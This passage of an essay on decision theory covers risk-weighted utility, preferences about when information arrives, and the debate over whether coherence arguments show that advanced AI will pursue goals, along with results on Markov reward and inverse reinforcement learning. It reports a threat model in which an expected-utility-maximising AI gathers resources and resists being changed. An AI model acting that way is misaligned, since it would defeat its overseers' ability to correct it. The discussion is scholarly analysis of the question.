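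However, without the assumption it is harder to learn the mother's utilities from her choices. Her choice to toss fits a value of 1.2 for "Ben gets it after a fair toss", but also 1.5 or 7. The usual lottery method can't settle the value, because some of the lotteries it needs are impossible. We also lose Savage's argument that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms must maximise expected utility. Faria reports a partial remedy from Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu, who argue that two acts with constant outcomes are enough if we consider only finite problems. But many of Savage's important results need infinitely many states.

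Another option is Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which Ethan Bolker put into axioms. Broome (1990) explains in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that it doesn't require anyone to imagine impossible gambles. Savage's theory might require someone to rank a gamble in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. Bolker and Jeffrey instead combine two possibilities with "or", leaving each possibility with the probability the person actually gives it.

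Their theory replaces independence with a weaker axiom, under which "X or Y" ranks between X and Y when the two can't both be true. The mother satisfies this axiom. Tossing the coin means "Abbie wins the toss or Ben wins the toss", and she can rank it between those two while ranking both above giving the treat to either child outright. But preferences over statements like these are less directly tied to choices. They also don't determine a unique set of utilities and probabilities unless the utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

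### Caring about the whole gamble

Lara Buchak thinks the repairs misplace the person's concern. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Buchak argues that people may rationally care about global properties of a gamble, such as certainty, which don't belong to any one of its outcomes. To tell that A is free of risk, we have to see that its result is the same in all three columns of the table.

Faria reports Broome's answer to this kind of objection, which is that a person's feelings about what might have happened are part of what does happen, so the effect of a global property can show up in each state separately. Fairness is harder to treat this way, because giving Ben no chance is unfair whatever anyone feels about it. Broome replied that an outcome covers everything that happens in its state, including how someone made the choice, and that it can also have properties that depend on what would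 have happened otherwise. For example, a ship that rots at the bottom of the sea without burning is still flammable. But Faria notes that Broome later decided that Diamond's fairness should not be part of the outcomes.

Buchak's own theory keeps the outcomes simple and adds a function r that represents the person's attitude to risk. To value a gamble, she starts with the utility of its worst outcome. She then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r of the probability of getting at least that much:

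value = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ that of the next worst, and so on. The probability of getting u₂ or better is p₂, and likewise for the others. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak describes Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p², so she values an even chance of 100 or 0 at only 0.25 × 100 = 25.

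Rhoda can make the usual Allais choices without any change to the outcomes. If £5 million is worth 1.5 to her and the other utilities are as before, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.985, so she prefers A. C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and D is worth 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.015, so she prefers D.

Pettigrew (2014), in *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, argues that Rhoda maximises expected utility if we describe her outcomes in more detail. She assigns utility to an amount of money together with the gamble it came from, such as "£5 million from B". This utility equals the utility of getting the money for certain, multiplied by a factor that depends on r and on the chances in the gamble. We choose the factors so that the ordinary probability-weighted average gives the same value as Buchak's formula.

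A common objection to such detailed outcomes is that each belongs to only one act, so we can infer nothing about other acts from a choice between two. Pettigrew avoids this problem by requiring a single function r to determine all the factors. Buchak had doubted that any redescription could be consistent without leaving the utilities too unconstrained, but concedes that Pettigrew's is.

Buchak also argued that utility should measure a person's ends, and that "£5 million from B" mixes an end with a means. Pettigrew replies that people reasonably care about how an end comes about. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, someone must choose between killing one prisoner and letting a firing squad shoot a whole group, including that prisoner. He can rationally think that the prisoner's death would be worse if he did the killing himself. Pettigrew sees no reason to permit such concerns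 only in moral cases.

But Pettigrew's new utilities are hard to interpret. Buchak shows this with another gamble, and the same thing happens with B:

| | Nothing | £1 million | £5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhoda's utilities | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| New utilities of these outcomes from B | 0 | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| Rhoda's utilities, all lowered by 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| New utilities of these outcomes from B | −1.99 | 0 | 0.05 |

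In the second row, winning £5 million from B seems worse than winning £1 million from it, although Rhoda would much rather have £5 million; in the fourth row, it seems better. Yet the first and third rows represent the same preferences, because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. So if there is a fact about which of B's outcomes Rhoda prefers, the new utilities can't represent it. Buchak calls them "a muddle" of attitudes to money and to risk.

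Pettigrew defends expected utility with an argument about estimates. Suppose Rhoda can bet on heads or on tails, and each bet pays 100 if it wins and nothing otherwise. She values each bet at 25, while an expected utility maximiser values each at 50. Whichever way the coin lands, Rhoda's squared errors add up to 75² + 25² = 6,250, and the maximiser's to 50² + 50² = 5,000. This shows that Rhoda's valuations are poor estimates only if a valuation has to be an estimate of what the act will yield. Buchak points out that it doesn't mean Rhoda will choose an act that is worse in every state.

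*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) examines the related question of whether people like Rhoda value a gamble only for its outcomes or partly for its own sake. It argues that if they value it partly for its own sake, doing badly in a series of choices doesn't show that they are irrational. The mother fits this description because she can value the toss itself as well as the treat that one of her children will eat.

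### Hope and the parking fee

Faria argues that hope, too, is a property of a whole gamble and not a consequence. In one example, Anna is on holiday and has left her car in a car park without checking the price. The fee will be the same whether she finds out now or later, and none of her other decisions depend on it. She would rather wait, so that she can go on hoping it is low.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory treats these options as the same, because they give the same probabilities to the same fees. We could add "with a day of hope" to the outcomes of waiting, but Faria prefers a model that the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus published in 1978. Their model represents time explicitly and lets the value of a gamble depend on when the person learns the result.

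For example, suppose a low fee is worth 100 to Anna, a high one is worth 0, and she thinks they are equally likely. Suppose also that a future worth v tomorrow is worth 10√v to her today. If she checks now, her future is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0 today, which averages 50. If she waits, her future is worth 50 on average tomorrow, which is worth 10√50, or about 71, today. So she waits. If a future worth v tomorrow were instead worth v²/100 today, waiting would be worth only 25 and she would check now.

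In this model, Anna can satisfy independence at each stage and stay time-consistent. She gives up reduction, the assumption that she is indifferent between two gambles with the same final chances even if she learns their results at different times. Kreps and Porteus had in mind practical reasons for wanting to know early, such as learning whether you have won a lottery before deciding if you can afford a steak. Ordinary outcomes can represent that reason, because the information changes what you eat. Anna's reason is different, because nothing she does depends on the fee.

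Faria objects to making hope a consequence mainly because we would then weigh it against everything else as if it were the same kind of thing. This isn't a strong reason to prefer the model, because the model also gives hope a numerical effect on Anna's choices. A better reason is that one formula can cover many delayed results. If Anna's attitude to waiting is stable, we can use what she does about the parking fee to predict whether she will immediately open a letter containing her exam results. But the formula represents only her preference for finding out later. It would fit her equally well if she had no hope of a low fee and just didn't want bad news to spoil her afternoon.

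## The twitching robot: any behaviour maximises some utility

A formula can fit Anna's choices about the parking fee without revealing what she cares about. The same problem arises when researchers use expected utility theory to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Many of them start from coherence arguments, which use money pumps and similar cases to support the axioms. A coherent agent, in this sense, is one that acts as if it maximised expected utility. The prediction goes roughly like this:

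1. An agent that isn't coherent will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, as the pizza customer did.
2. A highly intelligent AI system won't do this in any way that people can detect, because it would notice any mistake that they could.
3. So we should expect it to act as if it maximised expected utility.
4. An agent that maximises expected utility will gather resources and resist attempts to change it, which is dangerous if its goals are even slightly wrong.

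In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky defends something like the second step. He admits that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that if people can't see a machine harming its own interests in some way, it will look coherent to them in that respect, even if it is going in circles too subtle for them to notice.

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah disputed the fourth step. Shah argued that every possible agent maximises some utility function, so we can infer nothing from the third step about what an AI system will do.

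### A point for every twitch

Shah imagines that we know an agent's whole policy, which is the rule for what it does after every possible history. A history is the full sequence of its observations and actions so far. Shah then defines a utility function U for taking action a after history h:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent gets 1 at every step by following its policy and less by doing anything else, so its policy maximises the total.

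A robot that could do many things but only ever twitches maximises a utility function that gives one point for each twitch and none for any other action. Over ten steps it scores 10, and if it had stopped once to make tea, it would have scored 9. Similarly, giving a point for each action that matches the agent's policy works for an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and for one that follows a huge table of actions picked at random, one for each history. None of these agents seems to want anything, but each maximises a utility function, and there is no obvious way to exploit any of them.

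The recipe needs a correction if an agent's actions can affect how long it lasts. Suppose the robot's motor burns out after three twitches in a row, and it then earns nothing more. By resting at every third step, it could keep going and earn more points than it does by following its policy. A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out the remedy: once the agent has departed from its policy, it should get 0 at every later step too. Shah agreed, having assumed an agent that goes on for ever. These are the totals over nine steps:

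| What the robot does | Original function | Corrected function |
|---|---|---|
| Twitches until its motor burns out | 3 | 3 |
| Twitches twice, rests once, and repeats | 6 | 2 |
| Never twitches | 0 | 0 |

One reader worried that a twitching robot might be dangerous because it would want resources to keep twitching. Shah replied that the robot isn't trying to maximise anything. It could just be a motor connected to a random number generator, and if it breaks, it stays broken. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent that set out to twitch as much as possible would be a threat. Such an agent would rest its motor and might stockpile spare parts. But an agent that planned by the corrected function would burn out its motor at the third step, because it could score no more points after a single rest.

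Shah answers the objection that the robot isn't intelligent by pointing out that an agent could predict the future very accurately and never use its predictions to choose an action. He acknowledges that nobody would want to build such an agent. The case for expecting AI systems to have goals then depends on what people want to build, which we can't learn from any theorem about preferences.

Shah similarly argues that a slightly wrong utility function can be harmless. For example, a function that gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest might mistakenly give 1 to a history in which Shah stubs a toe. An error is more worrying when the function concerns something general, such as human happiness, and the agent works to bring it about. Shah still expects an agent with an explicitly written utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because a function that someone can write down has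 to be fairly simple.

### Histories that no two actions share

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) had already explained why the independence axiom loses its force when outcomes are whole histories. An AI system knows about the world only through its own actions and observations, so Hibbard takes the most general description of an outcome to be the complete record of both. Two different actions can then never lead to the same outcome, because the record includes the action.

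One of Allais's choices is between a sure million and a gamble that pays a million with a probability of 89%. Independence requires us to ignore whatever the two options have in common. But "a million after choosing the sure thing" and "a million after choosing the gamble" are different histories. The options therefore have nothing in common, and people who make the usual pair of choices no longer violate the axiom.

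Hibbard concludes that completeness and transitivity are enough. Any complete and transitive ranking of histories corresponds to a utility function, and an agent that values each lottery by its average utility automatically satisfies the other two axioms. An agent that valued lotteries in some other way could still make choices, but they might change strangely as its probabilities changed.

Independence can still constrain an agent's preferences if we ask it to compare whole plans. Two plans can begin with the same action and differ only in what the agent will do if a coin lands heads. Both plans produce the same history if the coin lands tails, so independence requires the agent to ignore that shared outcome when ranking them. But someone watching the agent sees only the plan it carries out, not how it would rank the alternatives.

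Hibbard welcomes this generality. A utility function over histories can include rules, which critics often complain that utilitarianism ignores. For example, it can subtract points for each lie or theft in the record. The same generality also allows a utility function that the twitching robot maximises.

### When choices can count against the theory

The researcher John Wentworth objected that the slogan "all behaviour maximises expected utility" is misleading, because we often know what a system would do in other circumstances. Shah agreed that the theory isn't vacuous when we know this.

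For example, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a test of choices from different budgets that relies on a theorem of the economist Sydney Afriat. The theorem implies that someone's purchases are consistent with maximising a utility function if and only if they satisfy a condition called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. This condition extends the tobacco study's rule for households with fixed tastes from pairs of purchases to chains of purchases.

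Suppose a shopping program has £10 to spend each day. On Monday apples cost £1 and bananas £2, and it buys two apples and four bananas. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys four apples and two bananas. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only £8. The program therefore seems to prefer each basket to the other, and no utility function over baskets can represent its choices if more fruit is always better.

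The program fails the test because we decided in advance that the outcomes are baskets of fruit. It would still maximise Shah's utility function, which gives it a point for whatever it buys after each history. Wentworth replies that outcomes defined this way are trivial and that we usually have better ones. Limited resources are everywhere, and even a bacterium searching for food has to use its energy efficiently. Wentworth therefore expects coherence theorems to have real implications for the bacterium, and these implications might turn out to be false.

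Shah doesn't dispute this. For a particular system, it is often obvious what to count as a resource. Shah's target was the more abstract argument, which assumes only that a system is intelligent.

### Bales's three premises

Bales examines a similar argument about AI systems that are at least roughly as capable as humans, and divides it into three premises:

- *Exploitability.* For each of the four axioms, there is a money pump that works on agents who violate it.
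- *Avoidance.* These AI systems won't be open to money pumps.
- *Informativeness.* If we know that they act as if they maximised expected utility, we can make useful predictions about what they will do.

Bales rejects all three but thinks that each has a weaker version worth keeping.

Exploitability fails because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent would like to go on a trip, but would rather stay at home than accept any risk of death. If its trip carries such a risk, it will pay a penny for a safe one, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a billion. The penny buys some safety, so paying it isn't a sure loss, though it may seem excessive.

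Bales thinks that a capable AI system could have preferences like this. If its designers wanted it to reduce suffering, for example, it might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. A swindler might then ask it for £100 to prevent such a disaster. But he would probably be lying, and the system might see a better way to use the £100 against infinite suffering. Bales suggests that we could drop continuity, or keep it as a simplifying assumption.

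Thornley (2023) raises a separate objection, about completeness, in *There are no coherence theorems*. Thornley denies that any theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid such strategies by never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. The person in the earlier example couldn't say exactly what her mug was worth, sold it for $6 and might buy it back for $9. When she sold the mug, she turned down keeping it for nothing. Under this rule she won't buy it back, because she would end up with the same mug and $3 less than if she had kept it. Bales suspects that a money pump for completeness does work when the aim is only to model behaviour, but doesn't develop the point.

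The case for avoidance is that developers will work hard to make AI systems capable, only the best systems will survive, and AI will itself help to improve AI, all of which should remove weaknesses. But Bales points out that fierce competition hasn't made companies coherent. Many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Suppose Alice ranks three plans in the order Z, X, Y, Bob in the order X, Y, Z and Carol in the order Y, Z, X. Their board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each time by two votes to one. Boards still vote, presumably because few people exploit these cycles or because voting has other advantages. Some evidence also suggests that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. A more intelligent creature may have more detailed preferences, and so more chances to be inconsistent.

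A system gains nothing from being immune to a money pump that nobody will ever set up, and immunity doesn't stop anyone from lying to the system. Perfect coherence may also take more computation than any system can perform, and developers could put the effort of achieving it into other improvements.

An AI system that helps to design its own successor might have a reason to keep its cyclic preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but designs its successor to prefer A to C. The successor may then pay to exchange C for A, which is a worse outcome by the first system's standards. Bales therefore expects only some pressure towards coherence, mainly in situations that AI systems often face or where someone is likely to exploit them.

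Informativeness fails for Shah's reason. To rescue it, Bales says, we have to restrict the utility functions we attribute to AI systems. We also have to restrict the beliefs we attribute to them. Otherwise, even if we know that a man wants only to be rich and we see him throw his wallet into a river, we can still say that he maximises expected utility by supposing he believes the river doubles money.

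These restrictions need support. Bales suggests looking for it by studying how developers now train AI, or by arguing that capable systems will probably have simple utility functions. A utility function might also be broad in scope. For example, an agent might get one unit of utility for every chess game it wins, with no limit on where, when or how many. It would have a reason to survive and acquire resources, since both would help it win more games. This prediction depends on the goal having no limits, but an agent that wanted to win one game this afternoon would also maximise expected utility.

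*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) assumes that an agent maximises expected utility, but likewise notes that this is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. Bales wonders whether, once we know enough about an AI system's goals to restrict its utility function, we might learn more from that knowledge than from the theory. Bales would keep expected utility theory as one model among several.

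### Preferences inside the agent

Many of Shah's critics accept the construction but dispute how much follows from it. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, for example, Fernandez (2019) calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) objects that Shah considers only what coherence logically implies. Coherence could make some kinds of behaviour more likely without making any kind impossible. Grace also argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has, not on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour.

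Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 version with morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But suppose it really wants its user to have a good membership and plenty of money, and weighs these aims differently in different comparisons. Then it has wasted money by its own standards, and has a reason to change if it can notice the waste.

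Grace uses two couples in parked cars to show that the same behaviour can have different causes. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other is arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The arguing couple will probably drive off once they decide. In the same way, a twitching creature might have conflicting preferences, and it would behave differently if it resolved them.

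Grace says pressure towards coherence can come from the agent itself, the people or processes that produce it, and competition from more coherent agents, and guesses that this pressure usually makes agents more goal-directed. A creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of trades, or to ride a dolphin. With a settled rate it wastes less, so it gets more of what it already wanted.

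This pressure doesn't rule out tastes that depend on the date. Grace accepts that a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is coherent, so it has no internal reason to change, but its owner might have a reason to change it. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI system then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you could have done better together. The pressure comes from the owner's preferences, so an owner who also valued red balls more on Tuesdays wouldn't exert it.

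Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had concluded in 2019 that Shah was broadly right, doubts that this escapes the original problem. Grace's argument requires preferences to be distinct from behaviour, but Grace defines a preference roughly as whatever tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes in many circumstances. Ngo replies that we would still be inferring preferences from behaviour, and Shah has shown how little behaviour constrains them.

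Ngo is right that Grace has no precise definition, but choices in many circumstances are better evidence than one sequence of purchases. We could offer the assistant a direct choice between a $5 membership with no restrictions and a $6 one for evenings only. If it picked the cheaper one every time, we would have some reason to think its earlier purchases were a mistake. We could still keep the other explanation by saying that the assistant cares about the order of the offers, but we would be adding that desire only to keep the explanation.

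Grace doesn't claim that advanced AI will certainly have goals. The pressure towards goals may be weak, since humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years. Coherence arguments also may not apply to a system that has no preferences, only a tendency to act in certain ways. This is close to Shah's position that coherence arguments can't show that an agent must care about something unless we assume that it already does.

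### Favouring simple utility functions

Abram Demski and others have suggested restricting utility functions differently, by favouring simple ones. Shah's recipe gives the random agent a very complicated one. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each step and then makes one of two observations. A random policy for ten steps needs a table with 349,525 entries, one for each history after which the agent might have to act. For twenty steps it needs about 367 billion. The co-author who corrected Shah's construction argued that a table for a realistic agent would be larger than the universe, so nobody could build one.

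But requiring simplicity doesn't exclude the twitching robot. "Always twitch" is about as simple as a policy can be, and "one point per twitch" is a simple utility function. Shah used this example in reply.

A better test might compare the length of the utility function with the length of the behaviour it explains. "One point for each game won" is short, but a list of the moves a strong chess program would make in every position is enormous. If we know the program is good at winning, we can predict a great deal from the short description. The robot's utility function doesn't shorten anything, because we could describe the twitching just as briefly without it.

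This test also helps with tastes that depend on the date. We can write the Californian commuter's timetable in one line and use it to predict her travels for years. If a fruit trader's tastes changed in a new way on every lap, we would need a new entry for each lap, and we could write it only after seeing what she did. But how simple a function looks depends on the language we write it in. We would also need evidence that AI systems tend to end up with simple utility functions, whichever language we choose.

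### Training that rewards results

In a more recent comment on Shah's post, Yudkowsky objected that Shah misses how the argument works. He said the theoretical part is the usual money pump, and the practical part is that almost any training environment that grades an AI system on later results will give lower grades to strategies that go in circles. Natural selection did something similar to animals, which is why most of them act as if they had ranked their desires. Training will weed out these strategies even if a peculiar preference over histories could make them count as rational.

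For instance, suppose the training rewards a trader for the fruit and money it has at the end. If it swaps its apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, it scores three pence less than if it had kept its apple. If the training instead rewarded the trader for having each fruit at the right time, as in the table of dated fruit, the same trades would get the highest score.

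Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied that the full argument has two parts. The first is a reason to think that an AI system will care about outcomes, meaning what the world is like later on. The second is that a very capable system that cares about outcomes will be dangerous. Shah's point is that we can't leave out the first part, and Yudkowsky has now supplied it with a claim about training. Byrnes considers this a perfectly good way to supply it and adds that developers already train AI systems this way, for example through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a model's answer is correct or its task complete. But he sees Yudkowsky's claim as a prediction about what developers will do, not a coherence argument. Another participant thought that the term "coherence argument" had always covered both parts.

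Byrnes also gives an example in which coherence theorems fail to predict anything. A class of teenagers plays a stock market game with pretend money. None of them cares about winning; they all want the share prices to show their favourite funny numbers, so they will pass up obvious chances for profit. Someone replied that these students would soon run out of money and that traders with coherent strategies would dominate the market. That is likely if at least one student wants the money, but nobody in Byrnes's class does.

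How far an AI system will care about outcomes is therefore a separate question. According to *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* (2024), Byrnes has argued that powerful agents will care about future states of the world at least to some extent. Byrnes thinks the most alarming predictions depend on the assumption that these agents will care about almost nothing else, which Byrnes doesn't consider inevitable. If we make a strong assumption of this kind, we can prove more. For example, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) studies agents that value only the state of the world at a final time.

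Shah and Bales have shown that the axioms alone don't imply that an AI system will have dangerous goals, or any goals in the ordinary sense. Grace and Yudkowsky have given good reasons to expect that people will rarely build anything like the twitching robot, but those reasons rest on facts about training, competition and design. Ngo said in 2019 that if we have to rely on such facts, coherence arguments don't add very much. They do show that an agent that cares about later results and has limited means will waste less if it makes its trade-offs consistent.

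Both sides were still restating their positions in 2026. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, a post that links to Shah's, appeared in May. In September, *Math for AI safety* (2026) told mathematicians to expect AI agents to maximise expected utility, both because of the coherence theorems and because reinforcement learning gives an agent an explicit objective by scoring its actions numerically. The survey adds that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.

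## The one-way walker: what utility on states alone rules out

A utility function over whole histories can fit the twitching robot's behaviour because a history never repeats, so no two of the robot's choices can conflict. If utility depends only on the agent's present situation, the same situations recur, and some patterns of behaviour no longer fit.

Much of the work on this question comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves through a series of states, receives a numerical reward in each one, and learns to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards. Researchers call a reward *Markov* if it depends only on the present state and action, and perhaps on the next state.

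In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can express to an agent using only Markov rewards. They found simple tasks that no Markov reward can express, such as "always move in the same direction", though many researchers assume that a designer can express any task through rewards.

### Three stops on a circular path

Suppose a walker is on a circular path with three stops, A, B and C. Going right takes it from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, and going left does the reverse. Its policy assigns a direction to each stop, so there are eight possible policies. Alice will accept "always left" and "always right", but none of the six that mix directions.

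To succeed, she could try to make both pure policies optimal and every mixture worse. Suppose both pure policies are optimal. The walker that always goes left visits every stop, so left must be a best choice at every stop, or it could do better by going right somewhere. The walker that always goes right also visits every stop, so right must be a best choice at every stop too. If each reward counts for 0.9 of one a step earlier, and V(s) is the highest total the walker can get from stop s, then at every stop

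r(s, left) + 0.9·V(next stop to the left) = V(s) = r(s, right) + 0.9·V(next stop to the right).

A walker can therefore choose either direction at each stop without losing anything, and all six mixtures are optimal as well.

Alice might accept a weaker requirement, that one pure policy can score slightly below the other as long as both beat every mixture. Suppose she gives 1 for each step left and 0.95 for each step right. Starting from A, always going left scores 10 and always going right scores 9.5. But a walker that goes left at A and right everywhere else will move back and forth between A and C and score 9.76, so this forbidden mixture beats the acceptable policy of always going right.

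No other rewards would help. If always going right isn't optimal, then switching to left at some single stop would raise the walker's score from that stop without lowering it from any other. The resulting mixture does at least as well as always going right. The same argument applies if always going left isn't optimal.

Abel and colleagues' proofs contain a more general version of this. If a reward ranks a set of policies above all others, any policy in the set can be turned into any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. "Always left" and "always right" differ at every stop, and every policy that goes left at some stops and right at others is forbidden, so no reward can rank just these two above all others.

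Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and used a linear program to check whether some reward could express each set. In nearly every setting they tried, no reward could express some of the sets, and these failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Some tasks fail for a less interesting reason, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also discusses. If two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, they always get the same score.

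### Remembering the last step

Alice can't express the walker's task because a step left from B must earn the same reward whether it continues the walk or reverses it. She can fix this by adding the direction of the previous step to the state. She then gives a reward of 1 for the first step and for each step in the same direction as the one before, and 0 for each reversal. A walker that never turns round scores 10 whichever way it goes. A walker that reverses only on its second step scores 9.1, and one that reverses at every step after the first scores 1.

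This is redescription again, because it splits "going left from B" into two outcomes. But it adds only one detail, and the theory still rules out some behavior. For example, no reward on these enlarged states can make it uniquely best to repeatedly walk two laps to the left and then two to the right. The walker would have to act differently in the same state, because the state doesn't record how many laps it has walked.

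If Alice puts the whole history into the state, that restriction disappears too. No state ever recurs, and a Markov reward can represent anything that a utility function over histories can. But the number of states grows very quickly, which Abel and colleagues mention as one reason to doubt that an agent could learn from history-based rewards in general.

Another option is to give the agent several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that such rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies, but the agent is then no longer maximising a single number.

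### Left on even steps, right on odd ones

A similar limit applies to behavior that depends on the time step. Suppose a sentry stays at one post and looks left or right at each step. Alice wants it to look left on even steps, starting from step 0, and right on odd ones. If looking left earns 1 and looking right earns 0.9, alternating is worth 9.53, but always looking left is worth 10. If both earn 1, every pattern is worth 10. So alternating can tie for best but can never be the only best policy.

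For any fixed reward on a finite number of states and actions, an agent that discounts at a constant rate and faces no deadline can do as well with a policy that ignores time as with any policy that depends on it. The future from a given state offers the same rewards, with the same relative weights, whenever the agent arrives there, so an action that is best there once is best there every time. The agent can therefore pick one such action for each state and take it on every visit.

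The argument fails if there is a deadline. An agent with ten steps left might set off for a distant prize that it would ignore with two steps left. The argument also fails if the reward depends on the date. If Alice assigns a reward of 1 to looking left on even steps and right on odd ones, and 0 otherwise, alternating scores 10 and always looking left scores 5.26. To handle this case, she only needs to add to the state whether the step is even or odd. If she adds the full date, she can make any sequence of looks uniquely best, so the theory again rules out no sequence.

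Suppose the fruit trader's reward at each step depends only on the fruit in her hand, minus any pennies she pays, and not on the date. Then going round the circle for ever can't be her best course, whatever the fruits are worth to her. Once she holds her favourite, keeping it would give her at least as much from fruit at every later step and save her all the pennies she would have paid to trade. In the earlier table, the circle was her best course only because the value of each fruit changed with the date.

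### Working back from behaviour to reward

Restricting utility to states rules out some behaviour, but it isn't enough to identify which reward an agent is maximising. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring that reward from what the agent does. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell explain the main difficulty, which is that a large set of rewards will usually fit the same behaviour. A constant reward always fits, because every policy is optimal if every action in every state earns the same.

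So even a sentry that alternates maximises a reward on states and actions, but no such reward makes alternating the only best policy. To get predictions, we have to exclude constant rewards and then choose among the rest. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they also penalised rewards that are non-zero in many states. For a walker that always goes left, the first rule favours a reward for going left over a constant one. The problem remains in recent work. For example, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) want to use the inferred reward to predict behaviour in new environments.

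Watching an agent in many different environments can narrow down its reward only if we can assume the agent is optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. We see only the policy, and for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

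Here are three explanations of a walker that always goes left:

| What the walker wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing (every reward is 0) | It goes left whatever the rewards are |
| To go left (1 for left, 0 for right) | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Not to go left (−1 for left, 0 for right) | It takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

The second row is a version of Shah's construction. All three explanations fit perfectly, and more observations of the walker won't separate them.

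Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help us find the right one. Any pair of planner and reward lets us work out the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each explanation in the table consists of the policy plus a short instruction, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account of a human has to contain more. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify the size of each such bias.

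Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original. We therefore can't use simplicity to decide whether the hyperbolic chooser is a bad planner who wants money or a bad planner who wants to be poor.

This is a problem for the proposal to restrict AI systems to simple utility functions, which works best if we already know that the system plans well. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument has the same weakness as that proposal, because simplicity depends on the language, and in some languages the realistic account would be short. They also admit that their case for the complexity of human goals is mostly qualitative. But people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone, and that a machine would need some of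 them too.

*Math for AI safety* describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that lets us infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour if we know what it wants and that it is competent. Suppose an agent wants to cure a patient and must choose between two treatments, one for each of two possible illnesses. We vary the probability of the first illness and tell the agent what it is. If the agent switches to the first treatment when the probability passes 3/7, it must think that this treatment is 4/3 times as effective against its illness as the other is against its own, because 3/7 × 4 = 4/7 × 3. By repeating this across many changes to the environment, we can reconstruct the agent's beliefs about what causes what. But if we know neither its beliefs nor its goals, we can't determine both from behaviour alone.

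### Valuing only how things end

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, excludes constant utility functions and examines what is left. Its agent sees the current state, knows exactly what each action will do, and values only the state of the world at a final time. The agent's policy may depend on the time as well as the state.

Suppose a trader can swap any fruit for any other at every step, for free, and values only the fruit she has at the end. Her policy is to keep whatever she has. If this policy is optimal, an apple must be worth at least as much to her as a banana, because when she starts with an apple she keeps it although she could have had a banana. A banana must also be worth at least as much as an apple, because she keeps a banana when she starts with one. The same reasoning applies to carrots, so all three fruits must be worth the same to her, and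 then every policy is optimal.

The general proof works backwards from the final time. Suppose the agent can reach both A and B at the next step from either of two states, and goes to A from one and to B from the other. For both choices to be optimal, A and B must be equally valuable, and so must the final states that the agent goes on to reach from them. These equalities can form chains, because if X must equal Y and Y must equal Z, then X must equal Z. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a policy is optimal only for constant values exactly when such chains connect all the final states.

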